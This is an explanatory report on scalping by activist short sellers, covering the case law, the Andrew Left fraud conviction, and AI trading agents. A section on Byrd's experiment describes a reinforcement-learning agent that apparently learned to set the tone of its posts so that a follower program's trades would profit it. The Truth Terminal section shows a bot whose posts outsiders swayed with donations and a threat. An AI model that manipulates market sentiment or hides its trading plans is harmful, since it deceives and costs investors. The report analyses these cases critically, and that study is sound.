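The complaint is stronger for readers who copy the short position. On Grizzly Research's figures, a reader who shorted every target that didn't sue would have lost money on average, because the shares rose by 15.8 per cent. Only a reader who also held the index, which rose more, would have profited. Institutional Investor reported that in one bull-market year the average target had risen 27 per cent since the activist's report. An activist who closed the short position on the first day would have avoided that rise.

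### Three hypothetical reports

Suppose an activist shorts a company's shares at $50. The company has been inflating its profits, and the shares are really worth $35. In the first two cases, the activist publishes an accurate report, and the price drops to $45 within the hour and reaches $35 eight months later. In the third, the activist claims that nearly all the company's sales are invented. The price drops to $20, then climbs to $35 once investigators confirm the smaller fraud.

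| Report | Activist covers at | Activist's gain per share | Effect on a shareholder who sells after the first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, held for eight months | $35 | $15 | Avoids a $10 loss |
| True, covered within the hour | $45 | $5 | Avoids a $10 loss |
| Exaggerated, covered at the low | $20 | $30 | Gives up $15 |

The defence is strongest for activists who hold their short positions for months. They earn the full $15 only if other investors come to accept the evidence, and in the meantime they pay to borrow the shares and risk a short squeeze.

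Shareholders receive the same information and avoid the same loss even if the activist covers within the hour. But covering that quickly weakens the activist's incentive to be careful, because a false report that was equally convincing for an hour would also have earned $5 a share. Early covering therefore seems to be a reason to check a report more carefully, not to call it dishonest. It is deceptive, though, if the activist leads readers to think the position is still open.

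The exaggerated report is the worst of the three, although it could easily pass for a success. The company was fraudulent, its accounts will need restating, and its shares are worth 30 per cent less than before, so the activist was right by most measures that researchers use. But half of the $30 gain came from the exaggeration, at the expense of shareholders who sold too low. An accurate report would have exposed the same fraud, so the public benefit doesn't justify the extra claims. The activist was steering if those claims were added to push the price down further.

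An author can also exaggerate without saying anything false. The Insulet article said that the chief executive had "allegedly" told employees to bribe doctors, and Mitts observes that such a statement can be literally true even if the allegation is false. Readers can't count on a quick rebuttal either. *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (2024) cites a study by Brendel and Ryans in which only 31 per cent of targets responded, and notes that a company can't always answer extensive research immediately.

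### An AI analyst in the same position

An AI analyst could profit in much the same way. Its operator could leave the trading to a hedge fund, as Hindenburg largely did, so that almost none of it appeared in the system's own account. Some of the analyst's readers would be machines too. Mitts learned that trading algorithms were already using Seeking Alpha articles as a news source during the years he studied.

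The argument that short sellers need trading profits to pay for their research would probably be weaker for an AI system that can search thousands of company filings cheaply. Interviews, which the Adani report also relied on, would still cost money.

Other parts of the defence depend on a person or firm with a reputation to protect. Investors give more weight to short sellers with good records, and a human author who exaggerates can be sued or even imprisoned. An AI system can't go to prison, so any such deterrent has to work through its operator. But fear also keeps people from publishing accurate reports, and an AI analyst that nobody can threaten might expose frauds that human researchers would leave alone.

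The studies of established activists are a reasonable guide to an AI analyst with a known operator and a long record. An AI system that posts under disposable names is more like the pseudonymous authors on Seeking Alpha, and the evidence about those authors is much more disputed.

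## The law on scalping and on hidden intentions to trade

In the United States, the law on trading around one's own recommendations starts with *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1963.

### The Capital Gains case

The firm was a registered investment adviser whose monthly newsletter had about 5,000 subscribers, each paying $18 a year. Six times between March and November 1960, the firm bought a company's shares, recommended them to subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold its own holding at a profit within two weeks. It never mentioned these trades. Once it did the reverse, selling shares in Chock Full O'Nuts short at about $69, telling subscribers on the same day that they were overpriced, and covering at about $62 ten days later.

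According to the SEC's figures, some of which the firm disputed, the seven trades earned $19,674 in total. The firm's main income was from subscriptions, which brought in roughly $90,000 a year.

The SEC wanted an injunction requiring the firm to disclose such trades and any intention to sell or cover soon after publishing. Two lower courts refused. The appeals court, by five votes to four, thought the SEC needed proof of something worse, such as false figures, unsound advice or a scheme to raise the price artificially. The Supreme Court reversed, with one justice dissenting, and held that courts could order an adviser to make "full and frank disclosure" of any practice of trading on the effect of its recommendations.

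The case concerned the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which prohibits any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. Justice Arthur Goldberg, who wrote the opinion, gave several reasons why the SEC did not have to prove that the firm meant to hurt its subscribers or that any of them lost money. Congress had wanted to expose conflicts of interest, including ones that bias advisers without their noticing. Clients also trust an adviser to act for them, so the adviser owes them more candour than a stranger selling land owes a buyer. And the SEC was asking only for future disclosure, for which courts had traditionally required less proof than for damages.

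The firm replied that its advice was honest, but Goldberg thought this was beside the point. An adviser who secretly trades on the effect of a recommendation has a reason to pick shares that will jump when the newsletter arrives, whereas the client wants shares that will grow over many years. Clients can't allow for that temptation if they don't know about it, and Goldberg did not think courts should have to work out an adviser's motives.

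In this report's terms, the SEC had to show that the firm had a stake and hid it, but not that the firm was steering. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, objecting that the firm had merely profited from the foreseeable reaction to sound and impartial advice. That may well have been true of some of the trades. The majority answered that subscribers should be able to judge for themselves.

The ruling let the firm keep trading as long as it told its clients. The court noted in a footnote that this was not a criminal case, where other considerations might apply.

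### Who has to disclose

The Advisers Act covers people who give investment advice for pay. A newspaper columnist or an anonymous social media poster may not count as an adviser. The main American rule for them is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which applies to anyone and prohibits deception in connection with buying or selling securities. But silence is usually deceptive only if the person had a duty to speak, and courts have disagreed about when a publisher owes that duty to readers.

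In *Zweig v. Hearst Corp.* (1979), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a financial columnist had a duty to tell readers about his discounted shares and his intention to sell after his column appeared. Alex Campbell, who wrote for a Los Angeles newspaper, had bought 5,000 shares directly from a small company at $2 each, below the market price. He then praised the company in his column. The price rose, and the next day he sold 2,000 shares at $5, recovering everything he had paid. The plaintiffs had agreed to merge their own business into the company in exchange for its shares. The number they received depended on the market price, so the column left them with fewer shares.

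A year later the Supreme Court made this kind of claim harder to win. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), it overturned the conviction of a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he was printing and bought their shares. It held that a duty to disclose valuable information has to come from something like a relationship of trust, not just from having the information. It is debatable whether a columnist has such a relationship with thousands of unknown readers, so the authority of *Zweig* has been uncertain ever since.

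Prosecutors brought mail and wire fraud charges alongside securities charges in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987). R. Foster Winans, who co-wrote an influential column in the Wall Street Journal, told two stockbrokers in advance what about 27 of the columns would say. The group's trades made around $690,000. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the mail and wire fraud convictions because the timing and contents of the columns were the newspaper's confidential property and Winans had misused them. The Court split evenly on the securities charges, which left those convictions standing without setting a precedent.

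The victim in *Carpenter* was therefore the employer, not the readers, so the same theory doesn't work against publishers who own their research. The appeals court had remarked that the Journal might be able to trade lawfully ahead of its own articles, although a reputable paper would be unlikely to risk its name that way. An activist short seller is in roughly the Journal's position, except that readers expect it to trade.

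In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court decided which publishers the Advisers Act covers. Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after several criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money, but he kept publishing investment newsletters. The Act excludes genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation. The Court held that Lowe's newsletters qualified for this exclusion because they offered everyone the same commentary and did not advise individual clients. It took "genuine" to mean that a publication contains disinterested commentary rather than promotion by a tout, and "regular" to mean that the publisher doesn't time issues to market events. There was no evidence that Lowe had used his newsletters to promote shares he owned.

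A publisher who secretly trades around each issue might therefore lose the exclusion. The SEC made that argument in *SEC v. Park* (2000) against Park, a day trader known online as Tokyo Joe. Members paid him a monthly fee for stock picks and access to a chat room. According to the SEC, he bought shares before recommending them, sold while members were buying, and took shares from a company in return for promoting it. Park argued that he was only a publisher. A federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss the case, because Park had also answered members' individual questions and because the SEC's allegations, if true, meant his commentary was not disinterested. Park later settled.

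An AI system that sends everyone the same market commentary looks more like Lowe's newsletter, while one that answers a user's questions about their own savings looks more like Park's chat room. The operator of the second system would probably find it harder to claim the exclusion.

### The European rules

Under Article 12(2)(d) of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, it is market manipulation to take a position in a financial instrument, use access to traditional or electronic media to voice an opinion about it, and then profit from the opinion's effect on the price. The provision doesn't apply if the person disclosed the conflict of interest to the public at the same time, "in a proper and effective way". A court doesn't have to decide whether the publisher owes readers a duty.

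The article describes scalping almost exactly, and it covers honest opinions as well as dishonest ones. It has no exception for people who are not advisers, so a teenager with a large social media following could break it. The text doesn't mention intent, although a separate directive on criminal penalties focuses on serious and intentional manipulation.

Article 20 also requires people who produce or pass on investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present them objectively and to disclose their interests, whether or not anyone profits. The definition of a recommendation includes an opinion on the present or future price of a share, if the author intends it for the public, so a bare price forecast can qualify. More detailed rules require investment firms, independent analysts and people who regularly present themselves as experts to disclose any net position above 0.5 per cent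 of a company's share capital and say whether it is long or short. In a company worth €10 billion, that threshold is €50 million. Authors must still disclose a smaller position if it could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

EU law also addresses outsiders who learn of a forthcoming article more directly than *Carpenter* does. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that news of a coming press article about a takeover rumour can be inside information. But the regulation does not treat people as insiders merely for acting on their own trading plans, so an activist who shorts a company before publishing isn't an insider dealer for that reason alone.

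Article 12(2)(d) leaves unclear how much the publisher has to disclose. A publisher that writes "We are short" reveals a conflict of interest, but not that it plans to close the position within hours. A regulator could argue that disclosure without that fact is not "effective", and a publisher could answer that the article requires it to disclose only the conflict. The same question decided much of the most important American case.

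### The case against Andrew Left

Andrew Left published commentary on companies under the name Citron Research and often appeared on business television. In July 2024, federal prosecutors charged him with one count of running a securities fraud scheme, 17 counts of securities fraud and one count of lying to investigators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Andrew Left* put his profits at $16 million or more. The government's figure had risen to $21 million by the time of the verdict.

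Prosecutors set out their theory most fully in the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026), which replaced the original charges that February. They alleged that Left knew his commentary moved prices, took positions just before publishing it, and closed them within hours or even minutes. They also alleged that he hid his intention to close his positions so soon, because this worked only if investors believed that he meant what he wrote and was betting on it.

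The best-known example is a bet that Nvidia's share price would rise. At 8:40 on the morning of November 20, 2018, Left asked a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money". He wanted an argument that the share had fallen too far, drawn from the best ideas in other analysts' notes. Later that morning he added to his long positions, partly with call options that would expire in three days. At 10:17, with the share trading at about $144, he announced on Twitter that Citron was buying Nvidia and expected it to reach $165 before $120.

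Before noon he had sold everything he had held before the tweet. According to the indictment, he sold at $150 to $153 and made at least $930,000. After the trial, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California gave a range of $150 to $151 and a profit of at least $960,000 in *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. Nvidia reached $154 on the day of the tweet and was back at $144 the next day.

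Nothing in the tweet was obviously false. Citron had bought Nvidia, and its forecast came true. The share price fell to about $124 in December but passed $165 by the following March without touching $120. A reader who bought on Left's advice and held through the December fall would have made money. Prosecutors complained that readers thought Left was also waiting for $165, when he was not.

In some cases, they said, Left had decided on his exit before he published. A limit order tells a broker to trade only if the price reaches a chosen level. The indictment lists several that Left placed shortly before announcing a very different target:

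| Company | Target he published | Price in his order | When he placed the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolarityTE (October 2018) | $2 | about $10.50 | two hours before publishing |
| Novavax (April 2020) | $15 | about $19 | six minutes before |
| XL Fleet (December 2020) | $60 | $27.50 | four minutes before |

XL Fleet was trading at about $25. Left told readers that the price would more than double and instructed his broker to sell after a rise of 10 per cent.

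Other allegations needed less interpretation. In August 2018 Left called Cronos, a cannabis company, a possible securities fraud and set a price target of $3.50 for its shares, which were trading at about $11.50. He began closing his short position 24 minutes later. That evening a television host asked whether his short position was still as large as it had been that morning. Left said that he had covered only a "small size", but by then he had closed more than 60 per cent of the position. The next day he wrote privately that trading against the small investors who owned Cronos was like taking "candy from a baby".

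Prosecutors also accused Left of secretly coordinating with hedge funds, which traded before his reports came out and paid him part of their profits. One fund paid him through a third party, which he invoiced for consulting work he had not done. Such partnerships are common among activists, and the arrangements behind Hindenburg's Adani report are one example. Prosecutors objected that Left hid his partnerships and told the public that Citron was independent.

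### Did the reports have to be false?

Left's lawyers argued in January 2025 that he had never published false information about a public company. At trial he testified, "Everything I wrote was what I believed to be true," as quoted in Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*.

The prosecution did attack some of Left's research. Its first witness, the head of a cannabis company, called a Citron report on the company inaccurate, according to the case history in Law360's *USA v. Left*. Left was also badly wrong about Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that an anonymous report accused of fraud in January 2020. He defended its accounts, and about two months later the company disclosed that much of its reported revenue was invented. But the indictment gives little attention to this mistake. It records that he began selling his Luckin shares within a minute of defending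 the company and had made over $1 million by the next trading day.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* refers to "false and misleading statements" in Left's posts and reports. The most important ones were about his own positions, confidence and plans, and about who was paying him. A jury could therefore convict him over a report even if every claim in it about the company was accurate, which is why the case alarmed short sellers who were confident in their research.

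### Half-truths, and "may" against "will"

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because the speaker leaves something out. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence. The Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. The child tells a half-truth by telling their parents that they had dessert, but is purely silent if they don't mention it at all.

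Left's dealings in Beyond Meat in May 2019 show the difference. Shortly before he called the company "Beyond Stupid" on Twitter, he was short about 496,000 shares. Within 13 minutes of the tweet, he had cut his short position to about 6,500. Five minutes later, when CNBC asked about his position, he replied that he had shorted "some today". The reply was true, but anyone who read it would have assumed that he was still short.

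Left's disclaimer said that he might trade at any time and had no duty to update readers. A spectator told Institutional Investor that the jurors asked for more information about it during the trial. The prosecution argued that Left wrote "may" when he knew that he would trade.

Courts have often dealt with this problem in companies' warnings to shareholders. In 1996 a New York judge compared one such warning to that of a hiker who tells his companion there might be a ditch ahead when he knows the Grand Canyon is a foot away. The Ninth Circuit, which would hear an appeal by Left, ruled in 2021 that Google's parent company could have misled investors by describing a risk as merely possible after it had happened. By the same reasoning, "we may sell" misleads readers if the publisher has already placed the sell order.

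The comparison is imperfect because a limit order is conditional. If XL Fleet had never risen to $27.50, Left's order would have gone unfilled, so he could not have been certain that he would sell that day. But he could easily have written that he planned to sell if the price rose by 10%, and almost any reader would probably have found that relevant.

Judge Virginia Phillips instructed the jury on half-truths, and the instruction is likely to be central to any appeal. According to Institutional Investor, Phillips noted that Left had engaged in half-truths by not saying that he planned to cover. But Carson Block of Muddy Waters, who objects to the instruction, says she told jurors to consider whether Left should have disclosed that he intended to close his positions. Block's version seems more likely, because a judge who told jurors that the defendant had misled people would be deciding the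 question for them.

Block has two legal objections. He traces the instruction to *Omnicare* (2015), where the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement, the document a company files when selling securities to the public, can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful implies that it has a reasonable basis for that belief. Citron was not selling securities and had filed no registration statement. Block also says that Citron owed no fiduciary duty to its Twitter audience.

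The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because Rule 10b-5 applies to any person and has similar wording about omissions, and in 2017 the Ninth Circuit applied *Omnicare*'s reasoning to cases under that rule. The second objection would be a good defence to a charge of staying silent, but it doesn't help much against a charge of telling half-truths, because anyone who speaks about a subject has to avoid misleading people, whether or not they are a fiduciary. If the Ninth Circuit still accepts *Zweig*, a publisher in California may owe readers a duty anyway.

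It is harder to say what an ordinary reader takes "Citron buys Nvidia" and a target of $165 to mean. Professional traders change their minds all day, and many would read the tweet only as a view of the share's value. Prosecutors read it as implying that Left would stay invested for at least a while. People who had followed Citron for years might have known not to assume that, but someone who had just heard about the tweet on the news would not have.

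Critics can also say that the rules were unclear when Left was trading. In 2020, a group of law professors that included Joshua Mitts petitioned the SEC to declare that closing a short position soon after publishing a report can be fraudulent scalping if the author did not specifically disclose the plan. A defendant could reasonably argue that the petition would have been unnecessary if the rule already existed. Prosecutors would answer that misleading people was already prohibited, and that Left did not need a special rule to know that "small size" was untrue.

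Left describes the case as one about free speech, and says in Semafor's *Short seller Andrew Left will appeal fraud conviction* that people don't understand how important it is. The First Amendment gives critics of companies a great deal of protection, but it has never protected fraud, and the dispute is about whether he deceived anyone. Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who watched most of the trial, has a different worry, because he thinks the government simply dislikes the practice of taking a large position, publishing and getting out fast.

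### The verdict and what followed

On June 1, 2026, after a three-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury convicted Left on the scheme count and 12 counts of securities fraud. It acquitted him on the other four counts, each of which concerned trades in a different company. The maximum sentence is 25 years for the scheme count and 20 years for each securities fraud count.

A month before the verdict, Phillips had thrown out the charge of lying to investigators because the alleged lie took place in Florida and prosecutors should have brought the charge there. But the jury filled in an old form that still included the charge, and found Left guilty of it. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reported that Left had asked for a mistrial. The request has some force because the jurors were never supposed to consider that charge, but the four acquittals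 suggest that they looked at the counts one by one.

Phillips set sentencing for August 31. In the week before, Left still planned to appeal after sentencing, and some institutions that invest with activist short sellers were waiting for the outcome before deciding whether to continue. He also faces a civil suit from the SEC over the same conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Andrew Left Loses Bid to Toss Out SEC Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the suit survived his motion to dismiss in April 2025.

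The jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and jurors don't give reasons. They may have convicted him mainly because of the television interview and the concealed payments. If so, the verdict is little guide to how the law treats publishers who merely fail to announce that they will cover their short positions. A Ninth Circuit ruling on the half-truth instruction would matter much more.

Two other courts have recently sided with the government in related cases. In October 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, revived the prosecution in *United States v. Constantinescu*. Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026) links the case to Left's. Prosecutors say a group of men with large followings on Twitter and the chat service Discord bought shares, talked them up to followers and secretly sold while the followers were buying, making about $114 million. The trial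 judge had dismissed the charges in 2024, reasoning that the followers had at most lost accurate information, which fraud law does not protect as property. The appeals court disagreed and sent the case back.

If that defence had succeeded, publishers far beyond Texas who hid a plan to sell could have argued that their followers got exactly the shares they paid for. Reviving the charges does not prove them.

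The other case was a civil one about scalping in penny stocks, the very cheap shares of tiny companies. Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial* reports that a New York federal judge refused a new trial to a trader found liable for a $2.5 million fraud, because the SEC had plenty of evidence. Penny stocks trade so thinly that one popular account can move their prices, and followers' purchases are often the only reason the promoter can sell at a good price. Left's case applied the same idea to shares of some of the largest companies in the world.

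### How short sellers rewrote their disclosures

Activist short sellers began changing their disclaimers after Left's indictment in 2024, well before the verdict. Muddy Waters had already been warning readers that it intended to begin covering most of its position on publication, and added only the words "possibly all". Block calls this the "Left Disclosure", partly as a protest against the jury instruction.

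The old wording was already much more informative than Left's, because "intend to begin covering" states a plan and gives readers an idea of its size. "May transact" is true of every investor at any time. The two added words reduce a small remaining risk, since a firm that promised to cover most of its position and then covered all of it could have faced the same accusation as Left.

In its notice, Kerrisdale Capital now invites readers to assume the worst. The firm says it had not thought such warnings necessary because it understood the law to allow any trading as long as a publisher said nothing false and told readers that it was long or short, and therefore biased.

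This sort of blanket warning protects the publisher well but may give readers less information than it seems to. If a firm attaches the same notice to every report, readers can't distinguish a position it will close in an hour from one it will hold for a year. A court could also find the notice misleading if a firm used it to look more cautious than it was, although no one is likely to sue a short seller for keeping its position open.

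American law mostly targets concealment. A short seller who publishes a report, discloses its position and its plan to cover immediately, and then does so has probably broken no rule if it makes no false statement about the company, even if it chose every word for its effect on the price. That the publisher is safe from prosecution does not establish that the disclosure helps readers.

### What a court would look for

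The cases apply different laws, but a court deciding whether a publisher had scalped its audience would examine much the same facts under any of them.

**A recommendation** doesn't need to contain the words "buy" or "sell". In January 2019 Left tweeted that the television company Roku was "uninvestable", without giving a price target or mentioning a position, and prosecutors still included the tweet in the indictment. Such cases are harder for prosecutors, because a bare opinion includes no statement about the author's own trading that an omission could make misleading. They would have to argue that the opinion was insincere or that the author owed readers a duty to disclose. Left made their job easier when, after closing a short position for a profit of at least $700,000, he deleted the tweet and wrote that Citron was watching Roku "from the side".

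The publisher must have a **position**, meaning that it stands to gain from a rise or a fall in the price. Shares, options and short positions all count. A share of someone else's trading profits could also count, so a court would look beyond the publisher's own account.

Selling soon after publication doesn't prove that the publisher had an undisclosed plan to sell, since prices move and people change their minds. Evidence from before publication is much stronger. Limit orders near the current price are hard to reconcile with a published target far from that price, and so are options that expire the same afternoon. A repeated pattern also helps to prove a plan, because one early exit might be prudent, but a defendant who exits a dozen companies in the same way will struggle to explain each exit as a change of mind.

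A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of information. At Left's trial, a former SEC economist testified that his tweets had a "statistically significant" effect on prices. This showed that the tweets mattered to investors, but showing that the hidden plan mattered would require evidence that they would have reacted less if they had known about it. Left's own conduct is some evidence of this, because he would have had little reason to mislead CNBC about his position if he thought that nobody cared. A future defendant might argue that such a plan is immaterial by pointing to firms that announce they will cover immediately and still move prices.

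**State of mind.** The SEC won against Capital Gains without proving that the firm meant to deceive its subscribers, but it sought only an injunction under the Advisers Act. Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC or a private investor must show that the defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was at least extremely reckless. Criminal prosecutors must prove intent to defraud beyond reasonable doubt. They could do so against Left largely because he had put so much in writing. He had offered a colleague "fast money", boasted about how easy his readers were to exploit, and explained that his reports on big companies were really a way of "switching algorithms", meaning the automated systems that trade on news. A publisher that is itself software might leave no such messages, so prosecutors would have to look for intent in the people who built or ran it.

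## AI agents that post and trade, and the question of intent

Andrew Left's messages gave prosecutors evidence of what he had planned. A trading program that learns by trial and error may arrive at a similar strategy that nobody planned.

### A trader that sets the tone of its posts

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent in a simulated stock market. The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action. Byrd gave it no other goal, and nothing in its inputs explained what its actions meant.

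About every 30 seconds, the agent received its holdings, its open orders and recent snapshots of the market's bids and offers. It then produced two numbers. The first was the number of shares to buy or sell, and the agent could hold or short at most 1,000 shares. The second, between −1 and 1, set the tone of a social media post. Byrd's software turned the second number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and put that phrase in a prompt to Llama 3.2, a small language model made by Meta. Llama then wrote the post in the voice of an opinionated stock analyst.

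The audience was a second trading program, which based its trades on the sentiment of posts in its feed. About once a minute, it took a random sample of recent posts and used a classifier to label each one positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence score. It added up the scores for each label and traded on the label with the highest total, on the assumption that prices would soon move the same way. Byrd had generated most of the posts in advance from real orders. He kept the feed offline to avoid "inadvertently committing securities fraud".

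The simulated exchange replayed real Nasdaq orders from five days for nine symbols: eight companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Both programs' orders went through the same exchange, so they could move the price. Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent only traded and 180 in which it also posted. These are the average daily results across the nine symbols:

| | Without posts | With posts |
|---|---|---|
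| Agent that could post | $533 profit | $803 profit |
| Program that followed the feed | $17 loss | $20 loss |

The agent's mean profit rose by about 50 per cent overall. It rose for seven of the nine symbols and fell for Alphabet and Palantir. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to set the tone of its posts so that the follower's trades would help it. If so, this is the plainest form of steering, because the agent stood to gain from the follower's reaction and was not rewarded for accuracy.

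The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the 50 per cent figure makes it seem. Results varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation above $1,000 for most symbols. If the trials were independent, the average rise of $270 would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for a ratio of at least two. Pairing trials from the same day might give a clearer answer, but the paper gives only pooled figures for each symbol.

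The source of the extra money is also unclear. When the agent posted, the follower's losses rose by less than $3 a day, about 1 per cent of the agent's extra profit. The rest must have come from trades against the replayed orders, whose original senders could not react to a distorted price. In a live market, other traders might have sold into an artificial rise and ended it. The agent also added only about two posts a minute to a feed that already had at least 100, and the paper doesn't specify how often the follower's sample included the agent's posts.

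Byrd infers the steering from the profits. He doesn't report whether posts became more positive when the agent held shares, or what happened when the tone was random. Either result would show more directly whether the agent had learned to match its tone to its position.

The agent also had the unusual advantage of being tested on the same hour of trading that it had trained on five times. In an earlier test without the follower, its average profit fell from more than $500 on the training hour to about $20 on a later half-hour. Byrd did not repeat this check with posts, so the experiment does not show whether the agent could steer a market it had not already seen.

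Finally, the follower could not learn to distrust anyone, so it gave posts from a trader who was always wrong the same weight as any others. The audience in the guru models, by contrast, lowers its trust after each wrong call. Byrd suggests replacing the follower with one that learns, to find out how much manipulation it takes before readers start to ignore the feed.

### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

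In 2024, a bot called Truth Terminal publicly promoted an asset that was in its own wallet. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, the founder of a digital consultancy, had set up an endless conversation between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Among other things, the copies invented a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture from the 1990s. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, Ayrey trained Truth Terminal, a separate model, partly on this material and gave it an account on X in June 2024. In July, the investor Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin.

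On October 10, someone created a memecoin, a crypto token with no business behind it, called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) after one of the bot's posts. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) attributes the token to an anonymous developer. Truth Terminal endorsed the token, and people sent GOAT and other tokens to its wallet. Within about a week, the wallet held more than $500,000 in crypto, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin*. GOAT's price rose about 70,000-fold, from $0.0000195 on the first day to $1.36 on November 17, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*.

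Part of the appeal was that the posts seemed to come from an independent machine. On October 20, a typo in one post led some followers to suspect that a human had written it. GOAT fell by nearly 60 per cent, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey then disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000, and had never traded it. He also said he controlled the bot's wallet, but that the bot wrote all its own posts.

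Blockworks agrees that the AI wrote the posts, but adds that Ayrey approved them. Ayrey told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he chooses among branches of the model's output and works towards the most novel. Dodge's *Slop World* quotes him as mentioning "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". These descriptions are compatible, because a person can shape what an account publishes by choosing among drafts that an AI wrote.

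Ayrey, who had a stake of his own, was an intermediary between the bot and its audience, and he knew more than the audience did about what the bot might post next. IQ.wiki quotes him as saying that trading on his "insider knowledge of how the token operates" would go against his integrity.

Truth Terminal probably wasn't posting to raise the value of its wallet. Nobody seems to have trained it on that value, and it had been posting about the same picture for months before the token existed. But a bot that reads messages from the public can end up serving the financial interests of anyone who writes a persuasive message, and people did try to influence this one. Dodge describes strangers who donated tokens in the hope that Truth Terminal would mention them, and says it once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added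 a filter to reduce its interactions about crypto.

### Why paper value is not profit

Journalists called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire based on the market price of its tokens, not on money it had made by selling them. Blockworks estimated in October 2024 that Ayrey and the bot together held about 0.3 per cent of all GOAT, or roughly three million tokens, all of them gifts. At the November peak, a holding of that size would have been worth about $4 million.

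A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, although few of them may have sold at that price. Many tokens trade through automated pools that hold both the token and money, and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose such a pool holds 10 million tokens and $4 million. The price is 40 cents, so a total supply of one billion tokens has a market value of $400 million.

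Three million tokens are worth $1.2 million at this pool's current price, but someone who sold them to the pool would receive about $920,000 before fees, and the price would drop to 24 cents. If the holders of all 990 million tokens outside the pool sold to it instead, they would receive less than $4 million in total. New buyers could raise that figure, but seeing a famous bot sell its own mascot token would probably deter them.

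GOAT's price has since fallen 99 per cent from its peak. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* puts the market value of all the tokens at about $14 million, so three million tokens would be worth roughly $42,000. In January 2025, Ayrey set up a foundation so that human custodians could help the bot enter into contracts.

### Agents with tokens to sell

Other projects sold tokens tied to AI agents that would supposedly invest or give investment advice on their own. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) started with 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects, identified 1,035 that offered trading or investment services, and studied ten of the most prominent.

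Only three of the ten traded with pooled money. Five gave advice or simulated trades, and two used passive strategies to earn a yield. Yu and colleagues could not confirm that even the three active traders were autonomous, because public blockchain records show a wallet's transactions but not whether a person or a program initiated them. The team behind ElizaOS, one of the two main toolkits for building these agents, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

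AIXBT is probably the clearest example of a publisher with a stake in how people react to its posts. It posts investment signals based partly on social media, and it has its own token, with about 421,000 holders. It managed only $3,393 in assets at the end of November 2025, so the token's price had little to do with those assets. If its posts attract attention, the token may rise whether or not the advice is good.

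The largest project was ai16z, later renamed ElizaOS, which promised a fund run by an autonomous agent. Its tokens reached a total market value of $2.7 billion in January 2025. The fund never held more than $23 million, so at the peak buyers were paying more than $100 for each dollar of assets, and most of that price must have reflected the story about the agent.

Yu and colleagues estimated profits and losses for 11 projects, including Truth Terminal, and for the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens. By the end of February 2026, the projects' treasuries had a net gain of $34.3 million, while the holders had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. About 62 per cent of the wallets had lost money. The top 1 per cent of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) had made $1.81 billion, or 81.4 per cent of all gains.

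By these figures, winners gained about $2.2 billion and losers lost about $2.4 billion, so most of the money seems to have moved between holders rather than to the projects' treasuries. Yu and colleagues think early insiders may have captured most of the gains, but the data don't identify the wallets' owners.

The median holder lost less than $30 in every project, including $3.93 in ai16z and one cent in GOAT. Aiccelerate DAO accounts for about $166 million of the $191.7 million net loss, although it had only about 1 per cent of the wallets.

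The method treats any tokens a wallet receives as bought at that day's price, even if they were a gift. A founder who received free tokens near the peak would therefore appear to have lost a large sum. The share of wallets that lost money depends less on a few huge accounts, although giveaways would distort it too.

Yu and colleagues compare the distribution of gains to that of a Ponzi scheme, but they treat it as a sign of an immature market and say it doesn't show that anyone intended to cheat buyers. All three work in the industry, Yu and Sui at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao at Ava Labs, a blockchain company.

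In April 2026, some buyers alleged in a New York class action that ai16z founder Shaw Walters and others had marketed a fund as autonomous and AI-managed when insiders controlled it. In an update from ElizaOS (2026), one of the developers replied that the suit had no merit and that the team had code to prove it had built what it promised.

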